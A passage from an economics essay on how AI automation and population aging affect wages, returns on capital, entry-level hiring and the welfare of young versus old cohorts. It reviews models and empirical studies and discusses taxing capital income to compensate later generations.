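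Most young people do not found companies, though. In the model, only a fraction of each new cohort does, and the rest work for wages. *Drifting apart* (Gârleanu, Panageas and colleagues, 2015) attributes a significant part of the growth in total stock-market value to new companies, whose gains go to a small part of the population. A 25-year-old who saves through an index fund usually buys into such companies only after their founders and early investors have made much of their money.

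Young workers could still benefit through higher pay. Kogan's *Technological Innovation* describes a model in which technology built into new capital helps workers while displacing existing firms and their shareholders. Workers benefit only if the new capital needs people to work with it. If AI replaces them instead, retirees could lose part of their savings to new companies, and most young people could lose wages.

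## What aging populations change

The models so far assume that all generations are the same size and have equally long retirements. In most rich countries, birth rates have fallen and people live longer. Fewer young people start work, which makes labor scarce, supports wages and gives firms a reason to automate. People who expect a longer retirement save more while they work. A growing share of the population is retired and may be spending down its wealth.

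The two-period model shows how smaller generations and higher saving affect wages. Suppose each generation is $n$ times as large as the one before. The savings of today's workers then have to equip $n$ times as many workers in the next period. If firms use only machines that people operate, the wage and the return on capital settle at

$$w = (1-\varepsilon)\left(\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,s}{n}\right)^{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}, \qquad R = \frac{\varepsilon\, n}{(1-\varepsilon)\,s}$$

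where $s$ is the share of wages that people save. Smaller generations (a lower $n$) and higher saving both raise the wage and lower the return. The table uses the capital share of one third and the saving rate of 30 percent from the running example, but with much weaker robots, whose productivity is 1.5.

| | Return without robots | Wage without robots | Wage if savers can buy robots |
|---|---|---|---|
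| No aging | 1.67 | 0.298 | 0.298 |
| Each generation is 20 percent smaller | 1.33 | 0.333 | 0.314 |
| People save 35 percent of their wages | 1.43 | 0.322 | 0.314 |

Without aging, nobody buys these robots, because ordinary machines earn a higher return. Either kind of aging pushes the return on ordinary machines below 1.5, and savers start buying robots. The wage then stops rising at 5 percent above its old level. With smaller generations, it would otherwise have risen 12 percent. Aging can therefore cause automation, which takes away part of what workers gain from being scarce.

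In this model, a shortage of workers no longer raises wages once robots are in use, because wages then depend only on robot productivity. In the running example, later cohorts still lose 13 percent even if each generation is 20 percent smaller than the last. A longer retirement reduces the loss slightly. People who save 35 percent because they put more weight on old age lose 10 percent, since they benefit more from the higher return.

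### Robots in aging countries

Countries with aging workforces install more robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, use industry data on robots in 60 countries from 1993 to 2014. They measure aging by the expected change between 1990 and 2025 in the ratio of people aged 56 or older to people aged 21 to 55. The period extends beyond the robot data because a robot lasts about 12 years, so a firm that buys one has to consider what workers it can hire later.

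The number of robots per thousand industrial workers rose from 0.9 to 5.1 in the half of the countries that were aging faster, and from 0.4 to 1.9 in the other half. After allowing for income, population, schooling, region and the initial age mix, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that a 20-point larger increase in the aging ratio goes with 0.15 more robots per thousand workers each year, or about three more over the whole period. That 20-point difference is roughly the gap between Germany and the United States, and it would account for half of Germany's lead in adopting robots.

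Causation could also run the other way, for instance if automation changes wages and so attracts or drives away young migrants. To rule this out, Acemoglu and Restrepo predict each country's aging from its birth rates between 1950 and 1984, long before firms decided whether to adopt these robots. The estimate barely changes. They also compare each country with itself before and after 2005, which removes the effect of any lasting national trait that might encourage both low birth rates and robots. The results are similar but less precise. Aging before 1990 does not predict robot adoption after 1993, which is consistent with firms responding to present and future shortages.

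Acemoglu and Restrepo find that the ratio of older to younger workers helps explain robot adoption. Once they account for it, neither population growth nor the number of people over 65 adds to the explanation. They argue that people under 56 do most manual production work, so firms replace them with machines when they become scarce. Consistent with this, aging increases robot adoption more in industries that rely on these workers. In the industries that are easiest to automate, aging raises output per worker and lowers labor's share of income.

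Whether automation hurts wages depends on where the pressure to automate comes from. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, robots that a country develops and adopts because its own workers are scarce never lower wages there. But aging countries export their robots, and firms elsewhere may adopt them without a labor shortage, in which case wages and employment there can fall. Young workers in a country with high birth rates could thus lose from a technology that aging countries developed because they had too few young workers.

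The finding on economic growth is weaker. In a short 2017 paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo found no negative relationship between aging and GDP growth. They suggested automation might be the reason, but did not test this. Chicago Policy Review's *The Older, the Better* presents aging as a possible source of faster growth. The absence of a negative relationship is not enough to support that, since other differences between countries could also hide a negative effect of aging.

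### From factories to offices

These results probably do not apply to AI. Acemoglu and Restrepo find the same pattern for other industrial machines, such as automatic welding equipment, but no effect of aging on the use of computers. Their theory suggests why. Older workers do relatively more office and support work, so aging makes people who can do that work more plentiful relative to those who can do manual production. If anything, this would weaken the incentive to automate offices.

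AI also spreads differently from robots. A firm can adopt an AI model developed abroad without building a production line around it, and may do so because the model is cheap, even when workers are plentiful. Wages can fall when countries adopt foreign technology without a labor shortage, and this case is similar. Aging could still matter in work that combines AI with physical tasks, such as elder care, but the robot data provide little evidence of how large that effect would be.

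### New goods or more robots

Aging can also change what kind of technology firms develop. Basso and Jimeno (2020), in *From Secular Stagnation to Robocalypse?*, model an economy that divides its research between innovation and automation. Innovation creates new goods, which only people can make at first. Automation then allows robots to make goods that already exist. The profit from a good that robots make, relative to one that people make, is

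$$\left(\frac{W}{q/\theta}\right)^{b}$$

where $W$ is the wage, $q$ is the price of a robot and $\theta$ is how much more productive a robot is than a worker. With the paper's numbers, $b$ is about 2, so a 1 percent rise in wages relative to robot prices raises this profit advantage by about 2 percent.

When birth rates fall, fewer people enter the workforce and wages rise. When people live longer, saving rises and interest rates fall, which makes all research cheaper to finance. Both changes encourage automation, and output initially grows faster. But automation competes with innovation for money and researchers, and higher wages make new goods less profitable. With fewer new goods, there is eventually less left to automate, and growth slows.

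In the model, the long-run slowdown can be severe because output eventually grows almost seven times as fast as the population. If population growth falls from 0.3 to 0.2 percent a year, growth in output per person falls from about 1.7 to about 1.1 percent. This result depends heavily on the assumption that people have to make every new good at first. Basso and Jimeno note that without it, aging could raise growth per person while labor's share of income falls. AI that could make new products from the start would be closer to that case.

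They use population projections for the United States and four large European countries, and find that aging increases automation in both regions, but more in Europe. Aging lowers labor's share by around 0.6 percent between 2000 and 2020. They cite estimates that the share fell by about 4 percent worldwide between 2000 and 2015, so aging explains only a small part of the decline.

The effects on young and old workers depend on how the labor market adjusts. If people retire later as they live longer, automation no longer increases, and older production workers benefit most. If young people can move into research, automation increases further, but the young researchers gain. Income per person in 2040 is about 15 percent lower in the main simulation than in either of these cases.

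The "robocalypse" in Basso and Jimeno's title occurs if robots become cheaper to make as automation spreads. Robot prices then fall by 40 percent in twenty years, labor's share drops sharply, and growth suffers because too little research goes into new goods. Basso and Jimeno compare this with the immiserization in Benzell and colleagues' model of programmers and code, but the cause is different. In Basso and Jimeno's model, aging makes saving plentiful, and the economy declines because too much research goes into replacing people.

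### How AI and longer lives affect the return on capital

In Yango's model of AI and aging, people choose how many children to have, and each child takes time a parent could spend at work. People may die before they retire, and a higher chance of survival makes them save more. AI raises wages in the baseline because Yango sets the elasticity of substitution between labor and AI at 2, below the threshold of about 3 at which AI would stop raising wages. With other capital and working hours unchanged, 10 percent more AI raises output by 1.4 percent and the wage by 0.35 percent, and lowers labor's share by about 1 percent. Wages would rise even without aging or the choice of family size.

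AI and longer lives have opposite effects on the return on capital. The table shows the largest or immediate response to a temporary 1 percent rise in AI productivity or in the chance of surviving into retirement.

| | AI becomes more productive | More people survive into retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Real interest rate | +0.08% | −0.2% |
| Return on AI capital | +0.43% | −0.11% |
| Wage | +0.03% | +0.14% |
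| Births | Slightly higher | −0.2% |

Better AI makes investment more attractive, so savers earn more. At first, they also shift money from physical capital to AI. Longer lives increase the supply of savings, which lowers returns but gives workers more capital to work with. Yango shows that these opposite effects on returns do not depend on the exact form of people's preferences. AI also affects fertility by making families richer, while a longer retirement affects it by leaving them less money and time for children.

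The model is more useful for the directions of these effects than for their sizes. In the baseline, each household has two children who each form a new household, so the number of workers doubles every period and the population is not aging. People live for only two periods, but the discount and depreciation rates are typical yearly values. Yango also finds that the short-run welfare loss from longer lives is much larger than the gain from AI, because workers cut their spending to pay for a longer retirement. That comparison uses equal percentage changes, but AI may well improve much faster than survival rates.

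Later cohorts can be better off despite a lower return if wages rise enough. Under the assumptions of the running example, if extra saving goes into machines that people operate and lowers the return by 10 percent, the wage rises by 5 percent. A cohort that saves 30 percent of its wages then ends up about 2 percent better off. If the extra saving only pushes up the price of land or existing shares, the cohort gets the lower return without the higher wage.

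### Do retirees run down their wealth?

Real retirees spend their wealth much more cautiously than those in the two-period model, who spend everything they own. Americans aged 75 or older live in households whose average wealth is well above the national average, according to the earlier figures on inheritance and asset prices. This snapshot exaggerates how well people preserve their wealth, because the rich tend to live longer and generations had different opportunities to save. But studies that follow the same people over time also find that many spend slowly. Mariacristina De Nardi, Eric French and John Jones showed in 2010 that the risk of living long and facing large medical bills can explain much of this caution among single American retirees.

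It also helps to distinguish between living off wealth and running it down. The National Transfer Accounts, an international project associated with the economists Ronald Lee and Andrew Mason, use this identity for each age group:

$$\text{consumption} - \text{labor income} = \text{net transfers} + \text{asset income} - \text{saving}$$

In the age profiles from these accounts, older people in rich countries consume far more than they earn, but public transfers and asset income cover much of the difference. High consumption in old age therefore does not prove dissaving. For example, a retiree who consumes 40 and earns 5 from part-time work has a gap of 35. If she receives 20 in public benefits and 18 in asset income, she can cover the gap and save 3.

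Slow spending weakens the argument that automation leaves the economy short of capital, because even modest saving by owners can keep the capital stock from falling. Wages still fall in the running example.

*Demographics, Wealth, and Global Imbalances in the Twenty-First Century* (Auclert, Malmberg and colleagues, 2024) finds that aging would raise wealth relative to GDP in all 25 countries studied by the end of the century, by about 19 percent in Sweden, 32 percent in the United States and 75 percent in India. The paper tests the "great demographic reversal", in which some economists expect aging to reduce the supply of savings because more people will be retired. It takes average wealth and labor income at each age in 2016, holds both profiles fixed apart from general growth, and changes only the number of people of each age. In the United States, about two thirds of the increase comes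 from more people at ages when wealth is high, and the rest from fewer people at ages when earnings are high.

The same method shows saving rates falling in 24 of the 25 countries. Wealth can still rise relative to GDP because growth slows too. In the long run,

$$\frac{\text{wealth}}{\text{GDP}} = \frac{\text{saving rate}}{\text{growth rate}}$$

A country that saves 10 percent of GDP and grows by 2.5 percent a year ends up with wealth of four times GDP. If saving drops to 8 percent and growth to 1.6 percent, wealth rises to five times GDP.

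The two-period model gives the same result. When each generation is 20 percent smaller than the last and nobody uses robots, retirees spend more than workers save, and net saving is minus 5 percent of output. But each worker still has about 40 percent more capital than if the population were constant, because the number of workers shrinks as fast as the capital stock.

Auclert and colleagues then calculate how far returns have to fall before firms and governments want to use all this wealth. At unchanged returns, aging would raise the wealth that people want to hold by about 32 percent, measured in logarithms. Each percentage point off the annual return lowers that demand by 21 percent and raises the supply of assets by 8 percent, which gives

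$$\Delta r \approx -\frac{31.7}{21.2+8.3} \approx -1.1 \text{ percentage points}$$

The fall in returns ranges from 0.6 to 2.5 points, depending on how easily people postpone consumption and firms replace labor with capital. In a model that adds bequests, later retirement and tax changes, the fall is 1.2 points. Returns therefore fall under a range of assumptions.

The projections assume throughout that future 70-year-olds will have as much wealth, relative to the general level of income, as those of 2016, who had spent decades earning wages. AI could undermine that assumption, because if it replaced much of labor income, today's young people could reach 70 with far less. Aging would still increase the number of old people, but not necessarily the number with wealth.

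The falling labor share has reduced demand for US assets only modestly so far. In *The Race Between Asset Supply and Asset Demand*, Auclert, Malmberg and colleagues (2025) find that the amount of US assets that households and foreigners want to hold at a given interest rate has risen by 390 percent of GDP since 1950. Aging, inequality, slower productivity growth and foreign buyers increased demand by much more than the falling labor share reduced it. Auclert and colleagues project that aging will add another 220 percent of GDP by 2100.

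Much of that money may never reach firms. Aging also raises spending on pensions and health care. Without higher taxes or lower benefits, the US government would have to borrow so much that its debt would eventually outgrow the demand for assets. Interest rates would then rise, and the savings of an aging population would pay for retirees' consumption instead of equipment that could raise young people's wages.

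### Japan

Japan's working-age population has shrunk since the mid-1990s, but average real pay has barely grown. Scarce labor was evidently not enough to bring large wage gains. It may still have had some effect, because slow productivity growth and the spread of part-time work held average pay down.

Some other aging countries have automated more than Japan. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that Japan had 13.8 robots per thousand industrial workers in 2014, compared with 8.4 in the United States, 17.1 in Germany and 19.7 in South Korea. South Korea was aging fastest of all the countries in their sample and also adding the most robots, which is consistent with firms automating in anticipation of labor shortages. Japan is not in that sample because its industry changed how it counted robots in 2000, so its own history cannot be used to confirm the estimate. Japan is home to six major robot producers,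 compared with one in the United States, and Japanese machines help spread automation to countries with younger workforces.

A lower saving rate need not mean less wealth relative to GDP. For Japan, Auclert and colleagues project that the changing age mix will lower the saving rate by 4 percentage points but raise the ratio of wealth to GDP by about 30 percent. This can happen if economic growth also slows. For illustration, suppose the saving rate falls from 8 to 4 percent of GDP. The ratio would still rise by 30 percent if long-run growth slowed from 1.6 to about 0.6 percent a year.

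Plentiful savings have also helped the Japanese government borrow heavily at low interest rates, which Auclert and colleagues see as an example of how aging allows more public debt. Other Japanese savings are invested abroad. Because Japan's population has already aged more, the projected increase in its demand for wealth is smaller than the world average. If private wealth is five times GDP, the model implies that Japan's net foreign assets will fall by nearly 30 percent of GDP over the century.

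For now, those foreign assets give Japanese retirees a share of AI profits earned elsewhere, even if Japanese firms are slow to adopt AI. A young Japanese worker who owns no assets gets none of that income. Her wage depends on whether AI in Japan mainly fills jobs left vacant by a shrinking workforce or also takes over work she could have done.

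## Entry-level jobs and the skills of new workers

Junior jobs teach skills that people need for better-paid work later. If machines take over junior work, later cohorts may have less experience, even in an economy with plenty of capital. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026), a working paper from the Barcelona research center CREi, studies this possibility in an overlapping-generations model. In this model, young people can gain skills only by doing a junior job, whereas in Sachs and Kotlikoff's model they buy skills with their savings.

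### A model of the career ladder

People in this model work in both periods of life and choose between two sectors. The traditional sector pays 1 in each period and doesn't reward experience. In the modern sector, the young do junior tasks, and only people who have done junior tasks can do senior ones when they are old. The modern sector produces

$$Y = S^{\alpha}(J+k)^{1-\alpha}$$

where $S$ is senior labor, $J$ is junior labor, $k$ is machine work that replaces junior labor perfectly, and $\alpha$, which is above one half, is the share of output that goes to senior work. A unit of machine work costs $\chi$. Without automation, junior workers earn $1-\alpha$ per unit of ability, so firms start using machines when $\chi$ falls below that. Wages per unit of ability are then

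$$w_J = \chi, \qquad w_S = \alpha\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{\chi}\right)^{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}$$

Cheaper machines lower junior pay because junior workers compete with them, and raise senior pay because each senior worker has more junior work to build on. The model has no lasting capital, and people can only lend to one another, so lower saving cannot cause any loss.

If machines are only slightly cheaper than junior workers, firms save almost nothing by using them, so senior workers gain as much as junior workers lose. A modern career then pays the same in total, but later. Young people value later pay less because they could earn interest on money received sooner. The table shows the effect on a person with an ability of 2.25, when $\alpha$ is two thirds and a unit lent when young pays back 2 units later.

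| | Pay when young | Pay when old | Total | Value to a young person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern career, no automation | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.50 |
| Machines 10% cheaper than junior workers | 0.68 | 1.58 | 2.26 | 1.47 |
| Machines 40% cheaper | 0.45 | 1.94 | 2.39 | 1.42 |
| Machines 70% cheaper | 0.22 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 1.59 |
| Traditional career | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.50 |

Without automation, this person is indifferent between the two careers. When machines are 10 percent cheaper than junior workers, the traditional career becomes the better choice. Pay equals what a worker adds to output, so a person who switches produces 2 over a lifetime instead of 2.25. The lifetime output of an equally able person who stays rises by less than 0.01. Asriyan and colleagues prove that long-run output always falls when the cost saving is small enough and rises when it is large enough.

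The loss takes a generation to appear. When automation begins, the economy still has all the senior workers who trained earlier, and young people who switch to traditional work produce more right away. Output therefore rises at first and falls only when a smaller group of experienced workers replaces the current one.

The result reverses if machines take over senior tasks. That raises junior pay relative to senior pay and draws more people into modern careers. Whether AI reduces the supply of experienced workers therefore depends on whether it takes over junior or senior tasks.

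### Why preventing the loss hurts someone

People who are already senior when automation arrives get the higher senior wage without having first accepted lower junior pay. Everyone who starts a modern career later is worse off if the cost saving is small. People in traditional careers lend to those in modern ones, so they may gain or lose depending on how the interest rate changes.

Asriyan and colleagues show that this outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning no policy can make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Banning the machines, for example, would restore junior pay but take the raise away from senior workers. The government could instead tax senior workers to top up junior pay. With machines 10 percent cheaper, a transfer of 0.078 would leave the person in the table slightly better off in both periods than before automation. But people who were already senior when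 the machines arrived would lose most of their raise.

This result assumes that labor and financial markets work perfectly. Asriyan and colleagues cite other models in which employers and workers don't receive the full social value of on-the-job learning, so automation reduces training too much. Policy could then help some people without hurting others. Borrowing limits also matter, since few 25-year-olds can borrow against the salary they expect at 50. These limits make low junior pay harder to accept, but they also lower interest rates, which helps those who do borrow. The combined effect on output could be positive or negative.

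### Robots and careers in the United States

Asriyan and colleagues apply the model to industrial robots, starting from the US economy of 1980. Each period lasts twenty years, and the traditional sector represents people outside the labor force. They estimate that robots can do 21 percent of the tasks in junior occupations and 6 percent of those in senior ones.

Assuming a cost saving of 30 percent, a figure from earlier work by Acemoglu and Restrepo, robots raise long-run output, including work at home, by 2.6 percent. The gain would have been about 3.5 percent without the shift away from careers that require experience. GDP, which leaves out work at home, rises by only about half a percent because labor force participation falls by 4.5 percentage points.

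That fall is suspiciously large. The actual share of men aged 20 to 59 outside the labor force rose from 10.4 percent in 1980 to 15.0 percent in 2019, so robots alone would explain nearly all of the increase, although Asriyan and colleagues acknowledge that other forces probably contributed. The assumed interest rate of 10 percent a year after inflation may be part of the reason, because it makes a dollar of pay twenty years from now worth only 15 cents to a young worker. At 3 percent, that dollar would be worth 55 cents, and delayed pay would discourage far fewer people.

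Comparisons between industries provide more direct support. Using US census data from 1970 to 2020, Asriyan and colleagues compare industries with the same overall exposure to robots. In industries where that exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated among younger workers, employment fell by about 10 percent more after 1980. The average age of workers also rose, and individual workers' pay grew faster from year to year, as the model predicts. But robots mostly do physical work, so AI could affect careers differently.

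### Young workers since ChatGPT

The best-known evidence on AI comes from the payroll records of ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI (how much of their work a language model could help with or take over) and compare employment by age in each group. In the November 2025 version, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16 percent relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for shocks to individual firms. Employment of experienced workers was stable.

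The August 2026 revision uses a simpler comparison and data through June 2026. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follow a fixed set of firms that together employ 3.5 to 5 million people. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of this age group in the exposed occupations is 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 divided by 1.10 is about 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

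Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in these firms fell by only about 2 percent, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the decline. The gap comes from reduced hiring. Young workers in exposed occupations did not leave or lose their jobs more often than others. The declines are largest in occupations where people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising where people mainly use it to help with their own work.

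The pay data fit the career-ladder model less well. In the model, junior pay falls, senior pay rises, and young people choose other careers. In the ADP data, base pay has changed little by age or exposure to AI, while firms have hired fewer young people. This suggests that employers are turning beginners away, not that beginners are refusing badly paid jobs. If so, the loss falls heavily on those who don't get hired instead of being spread across the cohort as lower pay. Pay may still adjust later, and the records omit bonuses and pay in shares.

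The gap may be smaller in the country as a whole, because ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13 percentage points in the ADP data but only about 2 in the government's American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero. But in professional, information and financial services, the gap was over 20 points in both sources.

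Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation reduces the estimated decline in the most exposed group from 18 to 9 percent. One possible reason is that something other than AI hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Another is that AI is good at the kind of knowledge colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

### Interest rates, overhiring and earlier downturns

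In *Looking for the Ladder*, Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) blame rising interest rates. They show that job advertisements in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising rates and more than six months before ChatGPT was released. They also doubt that companies could have reorganized work around an unreliable new chatbot within months.

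A general hiring freeze shrinks the youngest age group most. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and firms hire nobody for a year. Everyone gets a year older and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Older groups stay the same size because younger workers age into them. This happens whatever causes the freeze, so even if AI is responsible, a decline limited to the youngest workers doesn't prove that AI replaces only beginners.

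Interest rates probably explain only part of the decline. In a February 2026 reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that rates affect overall employment but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell disproportionately. In the August data, allowing for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the estimate, although that measure of sensitivity may not suit office work well. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) finds from government employment records that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed industries fell 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Tucker attributes at most a quarter of the relative decline to monetary policy.

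SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, lists remote work and overhiring during the pandemic as other possible causes. In the ADP data, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed ones, rose by about 13 percentage points to a peak in mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. Overhiring could explain the first 13 points of that fall, which had reversed the earlier rise by late 2022. The other 17 or so came afterward and need a different explanation.

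Past recessions produced similar patterns without generative AI. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) measures the ratio of employment in exposed industries to employment in other industries. This ratio recently fell by about 16 percent more among 22- to 24-year-olds than among 35- to 44-year-olds, compared with about 15 percent more around the 2001 recession and 18 percent more around the 2008–09 recession. In those recessions, however, exposed industries cut workers in both age groups, whereas older workers have recently kept their jobs. In a separate household survey, the estimated decline shrinks from 12 to 2 percent when Meng and Chen weight occupations differently.

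Studies of firms that adopt AI have conflicting results. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found that such firms slowed junior hiring, and Humlum and Vestergaard, who found that adoption was not the main cause of falling early-career employment in Denmark.

The latest unemployment figures are mixed too. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, finds that US unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI, especially among the young, because people take longer to find new jobs. But Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, find no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers. The result holds when they include graduates who want a job but aren't looking for one. Both findings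 can be true, because many graduates work in occupations with little exposure to AI or find other work when they can't get the job they wanted.

AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some office work. That explanation fits the timing, the fall in hiring and the link to how people use AI better than interest rates alone do. The national effect could still be much smaller than 19 percent.

### A late start or a lasting loss

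A person who starts a career two years late may catch up, so a shortage of jobs at 23 is not enough to predict a cohort's lifetime earnings. Research on people who graduate in recessions gives some idea of what to expect. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found in 2012 that a typical recession cut Canadian graduates' earnings by about 9 percent at first. The loss halved within five years and disappeared after about ten, as graduates moved to better employers. Less advantaged graduates could suffer permanent losses. In a 2010 study of white American men, Lisa Kahn found longer-lasting losses. Fifteen years after graduation, their wages were still about 2.5 percent lower for each additional percentage point of unemployment when they graduated.

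A permanent loss of pay adds up to much more than a temporary one. If pay is 9 percent lower at first and recovers steadily over ten years, the total loss is a little under half a year's pay. If it stays 9 percent lower for a forty-year career, the loss is 3.6 years' pay.

People who graduate in a recession recover partly because employers start hiring again. If AI does junior work permanently, entry-level jobs may not come back, and later cohorts will face the same problem. But a shortage of experienced workers would raise senior pay and give firms a reason to train people in new ways. Low starting pay would then be a poor guide to lifetime earnings, as in the career-ladder model, where workers with low starting pay earn more later.

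People who start work late also lose years of saving. The higher return in the running example helps only people who have money to invest. $1,000 saved at age 25 grows to about $2,500 by age 65 at the old return of 2.3 percent a year, and to about $6,300 at the new return of 4.7 percent. A person who doesn't save at 25 for lack of work therefore loses more when returns are high.

To tell a delay from a lasting loss, researchers would have to follow the same people from school through several employers and compare them with similar people who started earlier or trained for less exposed work. Payroll data show how many young people hold exposed jobs, but not what happened to those who never got one. They may have found work that teaches equally useful skills, or work with little prospect of advancement.

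The ADP data offer an early test of whether young people are entering exposed occupations a few years late or not at all. If they are entering late, the gap should close as they get older. If they never enter, it should spread to older age groups. In June 2026, the decline in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed was about 5 to 7 percent for 26- to 30-year-olds, compared with 18 to 19 percent for 22- to 25-year-olds. But most of the older group had started work before ChatGPT came out, since someone who was 22 at its release was still only 25 or 26. By 2030, people who were 22 to 25 in 2025 will be 27 to 30. A large gap at those ages, together with rising pay for experienced workers, would be a sign that fewer people had learned the work.

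## Taxing capital income to support the young

In the running example, better robots raise output at first but leave every cohort after the first one 13 percent worse off. As a remedy, Sachs and colleagues propose that the government tax retirees' capital income and give the young a grant equal to the fall in their wages.

Let $w_L$ and $\Theta_L$ be the wage and robot productivity before the improvement, and $w_H$ and $\Theta_H$ their values afterward. With capital $K$, the grant $G$ and the tax rate $\tau$ satisfy

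$$G = w_L - w_H = \tau\,(\Theta_H - 1)\,K$$

The tax applies to capital income net of the original investment, which is why 1 comes off the return. After tax, a unit of saving pays back

$$R^N = 1 + (1-\tau)(\Theta_H - 1) = \Theta_H - \frac{G}{K}$$

The young have the same income as before, so they save the same amount and capital does not shrink. With better robots, that capital produces more. Since output is the sum of wages and capital income,

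$$w_H + \Theta_H K > w_L + \Theta_L K \;\Rightarrow\; \Theta_H - \frac{G}{K} > \Theta_L$$

Retirees therefore earn more on their savings than before the improvement, even after paying for the grant. The argument repeats in every later period.

In the running example, the wage falls from 0.272 to 0.192, so the grant is 0.080. Retirees own 0.082 units of capital and earn a net return of 3 on each unit, or 0.245 in total. The government needs to tax these earnings at about 33 percent to fund the grant. After tax, retirees receive 3.02 per unit, including the original unit, compared with 2 before the improvement. This multiplies each cohort's welfare by $(3.02/2)^{0.3}$, a 13 percent increase. Output stays at 0.519 instead of falling to 0.423.

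### Efficiency and fairness

The scheme is a Pareto improvement over a world without better robots, but not over a world with better robots and no tax, because the cohort that retires as the robots improve gains 13 percent with the tax instead of 23 percent without it.

Other grants would also leave nobody worse off than without the improvement. The table compares four constant grants with that world.

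| Grant | Tax in the first period | Tax later | Cohort retiring as robots improve | Later cohorts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | +23% | −13% |
| 0.039 | 16% | 19% | +19% | 0% |
| 0.080 | 33% | 33% | +13% | +13% |
| 0.163 | 67% | 51% | 0% | +39% |

Efficiency gives no basis for choosing among the last three rows, since each makes one group better off at the other's expense. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) reaches a similar result for workers who complement AI and workers who compete with it. A range of taxes and subsidies leaves both groups better off than before AI, but that is no reason to prefer one point in the range over another.

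The outcome without the tax is efficient, even though most cohorts lose. Savers put their money where it earns most, and capital is scarce enough that any extra consumption for early retirees would reduce later cohorts' consumption by more. The case for the tax is therefore about fairness. Someone who thinks later cohorts should be no worse off than they would be without better robots will want a grant of at least 0.039, and someone who thinks those cohorts are entitled to the full wage they would have earned will want 0.080. Someone who thinks retirees are entitled to whatever their savings earn will want no grant.

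Climate policy is different in this respect. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes a carbon tax, designed by Kübler and colleagues, that leaves no generation worse off than under business as usual. This is possible because pollution wastes resources, and stopping the waste frees resources for compensation. If policy on robots had to meet the same standard, the government could not tax the first cohort at all.

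### When savers respond

The tax makes each cohort's gain slightly smaller than it could be, even though logarithmic utility fixes the saving share. If the government instead charged every retiree a fixed 0.080, no matter how much they had saved, people would save more at the full return of 4, and each cohort would gain 14 percent instead of 13.

The scheme also works when saving responds more strongly to returns. In the strongest case considered earlier ($\eta = 2$), people save 46 percent of their wages without the tax once the robots improve. With the tax, they save 41 percent of a larger income, so the economy ends up with 27 percent more capital than if the government did nothing. Each cohort gains 19 percent. If $\eta$ is 0.5, so that higher returns reduce saving, the gain is 11 percent.

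These results depend on giving the money to people who save. Atolia, Holland and Kreamer (2023), in *Growth, Income Distribution and Policy Implications of Automation*, assume the opposite: workers spend everything they receive, and entrepreneurs own all the capital and live forever. Workers are the majority and choose the tax. In the long run they vote for a higher tax on capital, but during the transition they vote for a lower one so that entrepreneurs invest faster and wages rise sooner. In the published version, *Optimal Taxes and Basic Income during an Episode of Automation*, the best policy for workers raises their welfare by only 0.7 percent and entrepreneurs' welfare by 21.6 percent. A government deciding how heavily to tax capital therefore needs to know who would have saved the money.

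### When capital can leave

Mobile capital is a more serious threat. Suppose one country taxes capital within its borders at 33 percent while robots elsewhere earn 4 untaxed. Savers build their robots abroad and keep only machines that earn about 5.4 before tax in the country. Workers then have less equipment, and wages fall by another 14 percent. Each worker loses 0.028 in pay, but the tax raises only 0.022 per worker to make up for it.

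The government could instead tax its residents on what they own anywhere in the world. Moving a robot abroad would then not lower its owner's tax, but the government would have to know about the robot to tax it. In their survey *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect tax havens and transfers within multinational technology companies to undermine capital taxes unless countries cooperate.

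A tax on residents also misses income that belongs to foreigners. This matters in the scenarios for the European Union in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026). Governments there tax labor more heavily than capital, so they lose revenue when income shifts from labor to capital. If the rates were 40 and 20 percent, for example, a 5-point fall in the labor share would cost a government 1 percent of national income. In the paper's main scenario, automation raises output by 12 percent, yet budget deficits grow by nearly 1 percent of output if public services keep up with demand. Holding services fixed in real terms would shrink deficits by 1.5 percent of output, but if foreigners finance all the new capital, deficits grow even with services fixed. New revenue from capital may therefore have to pay for existing health care and schools before it can pay for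 grants.

### Valuing assets and winning votes

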